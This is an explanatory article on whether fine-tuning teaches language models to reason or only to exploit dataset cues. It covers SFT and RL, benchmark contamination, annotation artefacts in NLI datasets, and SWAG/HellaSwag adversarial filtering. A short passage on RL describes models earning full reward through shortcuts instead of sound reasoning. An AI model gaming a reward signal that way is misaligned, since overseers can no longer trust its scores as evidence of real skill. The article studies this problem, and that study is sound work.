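# Do Fine-Tuned Language Models Learn to Reason, or Only Which Words Go with the Right Answer?

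## What could a model have learned when fine-tuning raises its score?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of a particular task. This usually raises its score on tests of that task, often by a lot, but researchers disagree about what the rise means. The model may reason better. It may also have learned which words tend to appear in right answers, or simply the answer format the test requires.

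Here, "base model" means the model just before the fine-tuning under study, even if its developers had already trained it to follow instructions.

### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works by imitation. The developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, and adjusts the parameters θ to minimize the loss. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives that loss as −Σ log p_θ(y | x), summed over all the pairs, so a smaller loss means that the model assigns higher probability to the given responses. This is still next-token training, but only the tokens of the response count towards the loss, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The response can be a full worked solution or a single word. If it is just "yes" or "no", the loss does not depend on how the model gets from question to answer, so the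 model can lower it by using any feature of the prompt that helps predict the right word. If it is a worked solution, the model learns to reproduce the steps too, though according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about training, it copies the expert's path without learning why the path was good. That seems too strong as a general claim, since how far imitation carries over to new problems has to be measured, but it is a fair description of what the loss rewards.

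In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This requires a way to recognise right solutions but no demonstrations of them, so the model can learn methods that nobody showed it. But if only the final answer is scored, a shortcut that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports an example from theory of mind, the skill of tracking what other people believe. After RL on a dataset with an easy shortcut, the logical consistency of the model's written reasoning fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, as graded by another language model.

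### Benchmarks, accuracy and chance

A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its parts: a problem to solve, a dataset with a training split and a test split, a measure of success, and a public ranking. Developers may do what they like with the training split. They keep the test split away from the model until the end, which makes it an in-domain test: new questions, made in the same way as the training questions. This guards against rote learning, because a memorised answer earns nothing on a question that the model has never met. The guard fails when test questions leak into the training data, and leaks do happen. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test questions of ZebraLogic, a set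 of logic puzzles, word for word in the RL data of the open model Olmo 3. (The Olmo team has since fixed the error.)

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. It has to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A score of 54% is well above chance on a four-choice test but only slightly above it on a two-choice test. Scores also vary more by chance on small tests. On 500 two-choice questions, someone guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of attempts.

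### Three explanations of a gain

Suppose a model scores 60% on unseen test questions before fine-tuning and 90% after. One explanation is that it learned a method it previously lacked, and that this method works on problems of this kind wherever they appear.

Another possibility is that the model learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on data like the training data without using the intended skill. The people or programs that write a dataset leave regularities in it, called annotation artefacts, and a model can learn those instead of the skill.

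The model may instead have learned the format. In that case, the base model could already solve the problems, but it rambled, put its answer where the scoring program did not look for it, or answered without working through the steps. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives this explanation for how fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples could bring a model level with OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning: the model already had the ability from pretraining, and the examples taught it to write out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought.

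More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model can learn the format in the first few hundred examples, then a shortcut that covers most of the questions, and also some real skill. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate these contributions. It tested four open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on yes/no questions about cause and effect, generated by a program called CLADDER. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. After SFT on 16,000 examples, with only the yes or no counting towards the loss, all four scored above 94%.

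Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among decision trees, on surface features of the questions: their length, the first, second and last probability in the text, and the presence of words such as "increase" or "overall". It reached 87%, so a shortcut could account for most of the gain, although this does not prove that the language models used the same one. Some of the gain also carried over to CounterBench, a separately made set of causal questions. The four models had scored at chance on it, and versions fine-tuned on 4,000 CLADDER examples scored between 59.2% and 71.5%. But the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so this gain could also come from a shortcut rather than real skill.

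The distinction between shortcut and skill is not sharp here. One pattern that Clarke and colleagues count as superficial is comparing the first two probabilities in a question about a treatment's effect. That comparison is the correct calculation when no third factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, so it is a shortcut only if the model makes it without checking the causal structure.

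### A worked example

Suppose a team writes 5,000 two-choice questions about everyday inference and randomly assigns 4,500 to training and 500 to testing. In one question, the office printer worked on Monday and jammed on Tuesday, and the model must choose which conclusion follows. Option A is that something in the printer may have changed in between, and option B is that the printer always jams on Tuesdays. Exactly one option in every question contains the word "may". Because the writers hedge true statements more than false ones, that option is correct in 80% of the questions.

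A model could learn the rule "choose the option with 'may' in it", which ignores the facts in the question and requires no inference. This rule gets 400 of the 500 in-domain test questions right, or 80%, because a random split gives the training and test data the same wording pattern. If a second team rewrites the 500 test questions so that "may" appears in the right option 250 times and in the wrong one 250 times, and changes nothing else that matters, the same rule gets 250 right, or 50%, which is the chance level.

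Real models rarely just solve every question or just follow the word. If a model solves a share s of the questions and follows the word on the rest, its expected accuracy is s + 0.8(1 − s) on the in-domain test and s + 0.5(1 − s) on the balanced one. If s is one half, these are 90% and 75%. The table compares this mixture with the other possibilities.

| What the fine-tuned model does | In-domain test | Balanced test |
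|---|---|---|
| Follows the word only | 80% | 50% |
| Solves half the questions, follows the word on the rest | 90% | 75% |
| Uses a newly learned skill, with one error in ten | 90% | 90% |
| Shows an ability it already had, with one error in ten | 90% | 90% |

Three of the four rows have an in-domain score of 90%. A team that sees only this score cannot tell which of the three models it has, and collecting more test questions of the same kind would only make the 90% estimate more precise. The balanced test reveals the reliance on "may" and, in a case this simple, also measures it, since the drop equals 0.3(1 − s). The test cannot distinguish a new skill from an old one that the format had hidden. To do that, a researcher has to return to the base model and try to draw the ability out by other means, such as putting a few solved examples into the prompt.

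The in-domain test is statistically sound. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish between the inferences people draw from a benchmark score. Inferring how a model would do on further questions from the same source requires enough test questions, drawn independently from one distribution and not used to build the model. The invented test meets these conditions, so 80% is a fair estimate of how the word rule would do on the team's next 500 questions. Inferring how the model would do on other benchmarks, or on everyday inference in general, requires further evidence that a random split of one dataset cannot provide.

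### Shortcut learning as a general idea

The problem is older than language models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped cases from across machine learning under the name "shortcut learning" and illustrated them with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing on pictures with the shapes in other positions, because it had learned position rather than shape.

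At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The experimenters intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the data singled out that rule. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on an in-domain test but fails on out-of-domain data, meaning examples that call for the same skill but differ systematically in how they came about. One of their real cases is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

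Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a model should not be credited with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. This seems right as a burden of proof, but it is not evidence that the ability is absent, and they expected neural networks to be able to acquire such abilities. Their examples also come mostly from image classifiers, and from language models such as BERT and GPT-2 that are tiny by present standards, so how much of the pattern holds for current models is an empirical question.

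### What would count as general reasoning

Testing whether a model has learned to reason requires a definition of reasoning that an experiment can check. The working definition here is that a model reasons generally, in some skill, to the extent that it performs as well after changes irrelevant to that skill, such as new names, new wording, another topic, or balancing how often "may" appears with each answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) gives a strict version. It pairs each problem in a family with several rewordings that leave the right answer unchanged, and a model is competent only if it answers every version of every problem correctly.

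They applied this to puzzles about who stands in front of whom, where "Amy is in front of Bob" can be reworded as "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 scored 77.5% on the original wording but got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs with readable answers. Average accuracy on either wording alone doesn't show that difference.

The working definition leaves out how the model reaches its answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which each result helps to determine the next step and when to stop. A lookup table big enough to cover every rewording would satisfy the working definition but not this one. The difference also matters in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined answers to science problems that had earned full credit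 and judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of them, depending on the model, rested on guessing, trying many values or some other invalid method.

Someone also has to decide which changes are irrelevant. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with invented direction words and told the models how the two words related, accuracy on the reworded puzzles fell to 54.6%, near chance. This could be read as a failure of reasoning, since the logic had not changed, or as a sign that the test now also measured a separate skill, learning a new word from a stated rule.

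Finally, a score that holds up on new data is weak evidence of reasoning if the same shortcut works on that data too. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked question-answering models by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, and compared this with the models' ranking on various test sets. The shortcut ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking on the in-domain test, but only 0.25 and 0.09 with the rankings on two of the five out-of-domain sets. They found that this is partly because datasets from different sources often contain the same shortcuts, so a model can use the same shortcut to answer correctly on both.

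## How does word choice give the answer away?

Writers' habits leave lexical cues in real datasets. These are words that predict the answer without settling it, as "may" did in the invented printer questions. Researchers have documented them most thoroughly in natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels for how they relate. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because it must be true. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it may or may not be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because it can't be true.

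In the best-known NLI datasets, the hypothesis alone reveals a lot about the label. It should reveal little, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. "There are animals outdoors," for example, would be a contradiction if the premise said that every animal was in the barn.

### How habits become cues

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues published in 2015, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a Flickr photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI, a successor with about 430,000 pairs, took its premises from more varied sources, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

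Writing many such sentences is tedious, and workers can save time by reusing a few methods. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, inferred several of these methods from the words that workers used. An easy way to write an entailment is to make the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal", "guitar" to "instrument", or an exact number to "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, workers added a detail the caption doesn't confirm, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a purpose. For a contradiction, they often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

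Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found three words for sleep among the ten most common words that strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI. Their explanation is that Flickr captions mostly describe activities, and a worker can contradict nearly any activity by saying that the person is asleep.

The ways workers wrote hypotheses affected length and word overlap as well as vocabulary. Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer, perhaps because workers made entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

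SNLI's instructions to workers may have encouraged some of this. Their example with the two dogs uses "animals" and "outdoors", drops the number of dogs, and adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of workers who saw a different example.

### What a classifier can do without the premise

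The standard way to measure these cues is a partial-input test called a hypothesis-only baseline. Researchers train a classifier on hypotheses and their labels, never showing it the premises, and compare its accuracy on new hypotheses with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that treats a sentence as an unordered set of words and neighbouring word pairs. Poliak and colleagues independently ran the same test with a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order. In 2025, *Entailed Between the Lines* repeated it with T5-XXL, a much larger language model, fine-tuned on hypotheses alone.

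| Classifier, without the premise | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| T5-XXL (*Entailed Between the Lines*) | 70.9% | 64.2% |

On SNLI, the much larger T5-XXL gains only four points over fastText, so simple word counts capture most of what the hypothesis reveals. On MultiNLI, the difference is ten points. The cues there seem to be subtler, or T5-XXL may be using world knowledge to identify hypotheses that are likely to be true.

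A high hypothesis-only score can come from world knowledge rather than an annotation artefact. Poliak and colleagues applied their network to ten NLI datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. The highest score was 86.6%, on a dataset with hypotheses about whether a participant in an event was, for example, sentient. The best published result with the premise included was 80.6%. The network had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is true and useful but is not inference from a premise. In another dataset, software had made many of the false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, and the network appeared to recognise them by their bad grammar.

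The network did no better than the majority baseline on four datasets. In three of these, people had only judged existing sentence pairs. The largest gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people were asked to write the hypotheses. This fits the idea that writing habits cause the gains, but the network also beat the baseline on two datasets where people had only judged pairs, and Poliak and colleagues saw no general pattern in how the datasets were built.

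A hypothesis-only score measures how well a model could do using only cues in the hypothesis. To estimate how much ordinary models rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into "easy" ones, which fastText had answered correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. They then tested three leading NLI models of the time, giving them both the premise and the hypothesis. The best model scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test, with 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's in-domain test, it scored 87.6% on the easy questions and 64.1% on the hard ones.

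They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap supports this, though it probably overstates the effect of losing the cues. The hard questions are those fastText got wrong based on their wording, so many contain cues for the wrong label, and some may be difficult for unrelated reasons. The model must also have used the premise, because it scored 72.7% on these questions and fastText scored zero. Like the mixed case in the printer example, it solved some questions and followed the wording on others.

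### Measuring how much a word reveals

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word w and each label c:

PMI(w, c) = ln [ p(w, c) / (p(w) · p(c)) ] = ln [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and p(c | w) is the probability of the label given the word. PMI is zero if the word makes no difference to the label's probability, and positive if the word makes the label more likely.

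Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times in a dataset with three equally common labels, and 900 of those occurrences are in contradictions. Then p(c | w) is 0.9 and p(c) is 0.333, so the PMI is ln(0.9/0.333), or about 0.99. A word that occurs ten times, nine of them in contradictions, has the same PMI, although nine out of ten could easily happen by chance in a dataset with thousands of different words.

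Gururangan and colleagues therefore used add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 to each count before calculating PMI. The frequent word now has 1,000 of 1,300 occurrences in contradictions, and its PMI falls only to about 0.84. The rare word has 109 of 310, and its PMI falls to about 0.05. With this much smoothing, words stay at the top of the list only if they are reasonably common and appear disproportionately in one class.

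SNLI still has its original hypotheses, so models trained on it are exposed to the same cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) lists the pairs of neighbouring words in SNLI's training data that are most predictive of a label, using a score that combines PMI with the logarithm of the pair's frequency. Each percentage is the share of a pair's occurrences that have the given label.

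| Label | Telling word pairs in SNLI |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "a human" (93%), "is outdoors" (88%), "an animal" (83%) |
| Neutral | "tall human" (100%), "a sad" (93%), "waiting for" (75%) |
| Contradiction | "nobody is" (100%), "at home" (93%), "is sleeping" (86%) |

Román Jaimes also trained ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained language model, and got 61.6% accuracy without the premise and 89.4% with it. Román Jaimes concludes that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably reflects artefacts rather than inference. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that receives both sentences may answer a question by inference even if a cue would have given the same answer.

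*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) later used the same model to test a training method meant to weaken such biases. It lists the familiar contradiction cues "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". But it gives the accuracy without the premise as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, so it is better evidence for which words matter than for the size of the bias.

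### Many weak cues

Even the strongest cues appear in few questions. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, which has about 550,000 pairs, a third of them contradictions. A rule that labels every pair containing the phrase a contradiction would never be wrong on the training data, but it would catch only about 1% of the contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues noted that the most predictive words are not very frequent, and concluded that workers used many different strategies.

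*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested this with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. With only the ten most informative words from SNLI, it barely beat the majority baseline. (It exceeded 60% with ten words on hypotheses that language models had written, so machine-written text can be an even richer source of cues.)

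Weak cues become useful in combination. Suppose a hypothesis contains three words, and for each word, 45% of the hypotheses containing it are neutral and 27.5% have each of the other two labels. A classifier that used only one of these words would be right 45% of the time. If the words are independent within each label, all three together raise the probability of "neutral" to 0.45³ / (0.45³ + 2 × 0.275³), or about 69%. Most of the bias in SNLI seems to build up this way, so deleting a short list of suspicious words would leave much of it in place.

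### Testing whether a word is too informative

PMI doesn't provide a threshold for calling a word a cue, and it ranks common, slightly lopsided words very low. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a significance test instead. If a word reveals nothing about the label, its occurrences should divide evenly among the labels, apart from chance variation. The test measures how far the observed share p̂ departs from the expected share p₀, in units of that variation:

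z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and p₀ is 1/3 for SNLI. For the word with 900 of its 1,000 occurrences in contradictions, z = (0.9 − 0.333)/0.0149, or about 38. For the word with nine of its ten occurrences in contradictions, z is about 3.8. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so they divided the usual 1% significance level by 28,000. This requires a z of about 5, which the rarer word does not reach.

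A very common word might occur 50,000 times, with 36% of those occurrences in neutral hypotheses. Its PMI would be about 0.08, low enough to ignore, but its z would be about 12.6. Many real words in SNLI follow this pattern. The two with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment is "there". These words look innocuous, but a worker adding a purpose to a caption needs "for" or "to".

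A large z means that the imbalance is real, but it can still be too small to predict the label reliably. Someone who answered "neutral" whenever the 36% word appeared would be wrong 64% of the time. To find out whether models pick up such small imbalances, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI, and recorded its predicted probabilities. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. Relative to the low-z words, the high-z words raised the label's probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had learned these associations, though Gardner and colleagues caution that a one-word input is unnatural and may not show how a model treats the word in a sentence.

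They also explain why a larger dataset doesn't help. In their model, a biased writer draws examples from an unbiased source but discards a fraction r of those that pair a certain word with a label the writer doesn't associate with it. With two labels, the share of the word's remaining examples that have the associated label is 1/(2 − r), or 67% if r is one half. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so more examples from the same writers don't reduce the imbalance. They only make it easier to detect, for the test and presumably for a model too.

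### Should a single word carry any information?

The test treats an even split as correct. Gardner and colleagues defend this by appealing to competency problems, tasks in which no single feature, such as one word, should give any information about the label. In their example, the word "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a test of language understanding.

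Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that almost no real text could meet this standard. He builds a small language of restaurant reviews, with sentences such as "The pizza was not too greasy". Each part of a sentence would be uninformative about sentiment only if reviewers liked all foods equally and used negation in exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. Ordinary writing is not this balanced, and a more complex grammar would require more such coincidences.

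Eisenstein also argues that the correlations are not all alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both appear more often in positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" does not change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail where people dislike pizza, but "amazing" is informative because of what it means. Word counts cannot distinguish these two kinds of correlation, so someone has to use knowledge of the task to tell them apart.

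Negation in NLI is harder to classify. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, discuss a premise in which a differential compounds to a hefty sum, paired with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise only because of "not", so the word is necessary for the label and a model should not ignore it. But it is not sufficient, because "not" also appears in true statements. Joshi and colleagues add that a word can be correlated with a label for more than one reason: "not" changes what a sentence means, and crowd workers also overuse it in contradictions.

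Gardner and colleagues' assumption is easier to defend for NLI than for reviews, because an NLI label depends on two sentences, and almost any hypothesis could have a different label if paired with a suitable premise. But a high z is best treated as a warning that the dataset permits a shortcut. It does not show that the word is irrelevant or that a particular model misuses it.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if every word has a low z. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four reviews in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so every PMI and every z is zero. A model can still get all four right by memorising the word pairs, but it would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Cues such as the ratio of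 sentence lengths can also span the premise and the hypothesis, and *UNMASK* (2026) points out that PMI for single words in one sentence cannot express these.

### Changing the writers or their instructions

If writers' habits create the cues, different writers or different instructions should change those cues. In *IndoNLI*, Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) built an Indonesian dataset with a procedure modelled on MultiNLI's. Computer science students wrote one part, and five of the researchers, each with at least seven years' experience in language processing, wrote the other. The researchers tried to cover a wide range of linguistic phenomena. A hypothesis-only model did worse on their questions than on the students', which they took as a sign of fewer artefacts. However, all the training data came from the students, so the researchers may instead have had different habits that the model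 had no chance to learn.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had the same two language models write hypotheses for recent sentences from Wikipedia under two sets of instructions. The first set was MultiNLI's, shown with examples from its training data. The second ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items on which everyone agreed.

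A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, 65.5% on the new items in MultiNLI's style and 41.9% on those written to avoid the cues. Negation appeared in 39% of the contradictions in MultiNLI's style. The two new sets are small, with 168 and 148 items, so each score is uncertain by seven or eight points, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The instructions and examples therefore seem to account for much of the classifier's ability to predict the answer from the hypothesis alone. The score of 41.9% is only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing, so given the margin of error, it is unclear whether any usable cues remained.

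## What did fine-tuning on SWAG teach the model?

People's writing habits can leave cues in a dataset, so for *SWAG*, a large test of common sense, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had one program write the wrong answers and another discard those that were easy to spot. Within months, a fine-tuned language model almost matched human accuracy on the test. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) examined what that model had learned and concluded that it had mostly picked up quirks specific to the dataset. Their experiments are convincing evidence that the quirks existed, but weaker evidence of how much the model relied on them.

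### Adversarial filtering, step by step

SWAG has about 113,000 questions. Each gives a video caption and the first words of the next one, and the model chooses the most likely of four endings. In one question, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. The right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In the wrong ones, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as the music plays, or watches dancers from the crowd.

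The right ending comes from the real caption, which a person wrote. A small language model wrote the wrong ones, and the researchers selected them by a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

1. For each caption, the language model writes 1,023 different endings. Nine of them start out as the wrong answers.
2. The researchers split the captions at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%). They train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
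3. In the test part, they find wrong answers that the classifier easily recognises as machine-written. They replace two per caption with unused endings that the classifier finds more convincing.
4. They split the captions again, train a new classifier and repeat the process until its accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the language model repeats words more often than people do. The classifier will learn this, the procedure will remove the most repetitive endings, and after enough rounds repetition will no longer reveal the right answer. But the procedure removes only cues that the classifier can detect. SWAG's classifier combined four small models, which used features such as length, vocabulary, short runs of words and the order of common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then compared each real ending with five of the surviving machine-written ones, and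 the researchers kept the real ending as a right answer only if a worker ranked it first or second.

The filtering removed the crudest cues. The word-counting program fastText, which had done well on SNLI without the premise, got only 29.0% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. People scored 88% and the best model 59.2%. However, a stronger model that received only the endings scored about 43%, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artefacts probably remained.

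### What BERT could do with 64 examples

BERT-Large, a model that Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia, reached 86.7% accuracy after fine-tuning on SWAG. To find out how much of this came from pretraining, Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned it on training sets of different sizes. The best earlier model needed the full training set to reach 59%, and BERT-Large beat that with 64 examples. It needed more than 16,000 examples to come close to human accuracy, where its improvement levelled off.

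Sixty-four questions cannot cover much of everyday life, so BERT must have learned most of what it needed to pass 59% in pretraining. The examples may have done little more than show it the task. (Scores from the runs with little data may be slightly too high, because the researchers reported the best validation score reached during training.) The later gains are harder to interpret. Thousands of captions could teach a model more about what people do in videos or, in increasing detail, how SWAG's language model wrote, and either would produce a slowly rising curve.

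### Taking away the context and the word order

To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained and tested BERT-Large on versions of SWAG with the context removed, the words within each ending shuffled, or both.

| What BERT-Large received, in training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and normal endings | 86.7% |
| Context and shuffled endings | More than 76.7% |
| Normal endings only | 74.8% |
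| Shuffled endings only | 60.4% |
| (Guessing) | 25% |

The version with normal endings only is a partial-input test, like the hypothesis-only baselines for NLI, so any accuracy above 25% must come from differences between the endings. BERT kept about four fifths of its lead over chance. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) ran the same test separately in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*. Their BERT model scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it, again keeping about four fifths of its lead. They took the 10.9-point drop as a sign that the model had some understanding of the situation.

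Shuffling the words in each ending tests how much the model needs grammar. "Sets her fingers on the keys" becomes something like "keys the on fingers her sets", which has the same words but no longer shows who does what to what. BERT's accuracy fell by less than 10 points, although its pretraining had included no scrambled text. Zellers and colleagues inferred that BERT was largely performing "lexical reasoning" over each pair of context and ending, meaning that it chose endings mainly by how well their words suited the words of the caption and made little use of the event they described.

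With both changes, the model had only an unordered set of words for each ending. It still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on the unaltered questions. The researchers concluded that fine-tuned systems probably learn mainly to detect differences in style between human-written and machine-written endings.

The table suggests that BERT could get more from the context than the endings-only result implies. Removing the context lowers accuracy by 11.9 points when the endings are normal, but by more than 16 when they are shuffled. The likely reason is that the context and the endings provide overlapping information. When the endings are well formed, BERT can often identify the right one without the context, so the context adds less. Shuffling hides some of the signs of the right ending, and the context makes up for part of that loss.

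### Were those cues what BERT normally used?

The results don't establish that BERT learned "lexical reasoning", because the researchers trained a new copy of it for each version of the data. A copy trained without the context will learn to use whatever in the endings predicts the answer. Its 74.8% score, like a hypothesis-only score, therefore shows how well the endings alone predict the answer, not how much the copy trained on normal questions relied on them. That copy scored 11.9 points higher, so it must have used the context for some questions.

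A more direct test would be to give altered questions to the model trained on normal ones. The model may do badly on scrambled text just because the text is unfamiliar, but only this test uses the model whose 86.7% needed explaining.

The ablations probably don't remove everything except style, either. A person who has read about a woman at a piano could probably unscramble "keys the on fingers her sets", and BERT might have learned to do something similar with short endings. Some wrong endings were also absurd in any context. SWAG's makers gave the example of riding a horse using a hose, and they deliberately filtered on style alone, which left such endings in. Rejecting them without the caption takes some common sense, though not the kind of inference SWAG was meant to test.

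Another experiment in *HellaSwag* is better evidence for stylistic cues, because it changed which model wrote the wrong endings and kept the task the same. The researchers repeated adversarial filtering on video captions with BERT-Large as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings the procedure replaced. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, it fell below 30%. If BERT had reached 75% through general knowledge of what happens next, that knowledge should have helped it with GPT's endings too.

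GPT, the better generator, left fewer stylistic cues, but its endings also made more sense, which explains part of that fall. Before further screening, people could pick out the real ending only 60% of the time. Even so, people did far better than BERT on the same questions, which suggests that BERT had relied on something people didn't need.

### A harder test, and what carried over to it

The researchers used the better generator to build HellaSwag, a set of 70,000 questions in the same format. Its contexts come from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. GPT wrote the wrong endings, BERT-Large served as the filter, and crowd workers screened out endings that seemed realistic. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, while BERT-Large scored 47.3% even after fine-tuning on the dataset's training questions.

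This low score is a biased measure of BERT's common sense, because the filter had selected wrong answers that BERT tended to classify as right. When the researchers filtered WikiHow questions with the smaller BERT-Base instead, BERT-Large scored 63% on them. But other models, including some very unlike BERT, also did badly on HellaSwag. The model that had reached 59% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag.

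The more useful evidence of what SWAG taught is how a model fine-tuned on it did on HellaSwag, where it scored 34.6% on the validation questions. It scored 86.7% on SWAG, but most of that drop comes from HellaSwag being harder. A BERT-Large fine-tuned on HellaSwag itself got only 46.7% on the same questions, so training on SWAG instead lowered accuracy by about 12 points. If anything, the true difference is larger, since the researchers note that their way of averaging slightly favoured the SWAG-trained model.

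On the WikiHow questions alone, the SWAG-trained model scored 28%, barely above chance, while the HellaSwag-trained model scored 42.9%. Zellers and colleagues took this as a sign that a model hardly needed to learn general commonsense reasoning to solve SWAG. That conclusion is reasonable, but the endings-only test is better evidence for it. WikiHow endings are about three times as long as the video captions and give advice rather than describe events, so the low score could be due to the change in length or subject as well as the loss of SWAG's cues.

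A model trained on HellaSwag scored about 15 points lower on SWAG than one trained on SWAG itself. It still scored 69% on the part of SWAG drawn from film descriptions, a source HellaSwag doesn't include. This could reflect real skill, or it could mean that a model trained to recognise GPT's subtler mistakes easily recognises those of a weaker generator.

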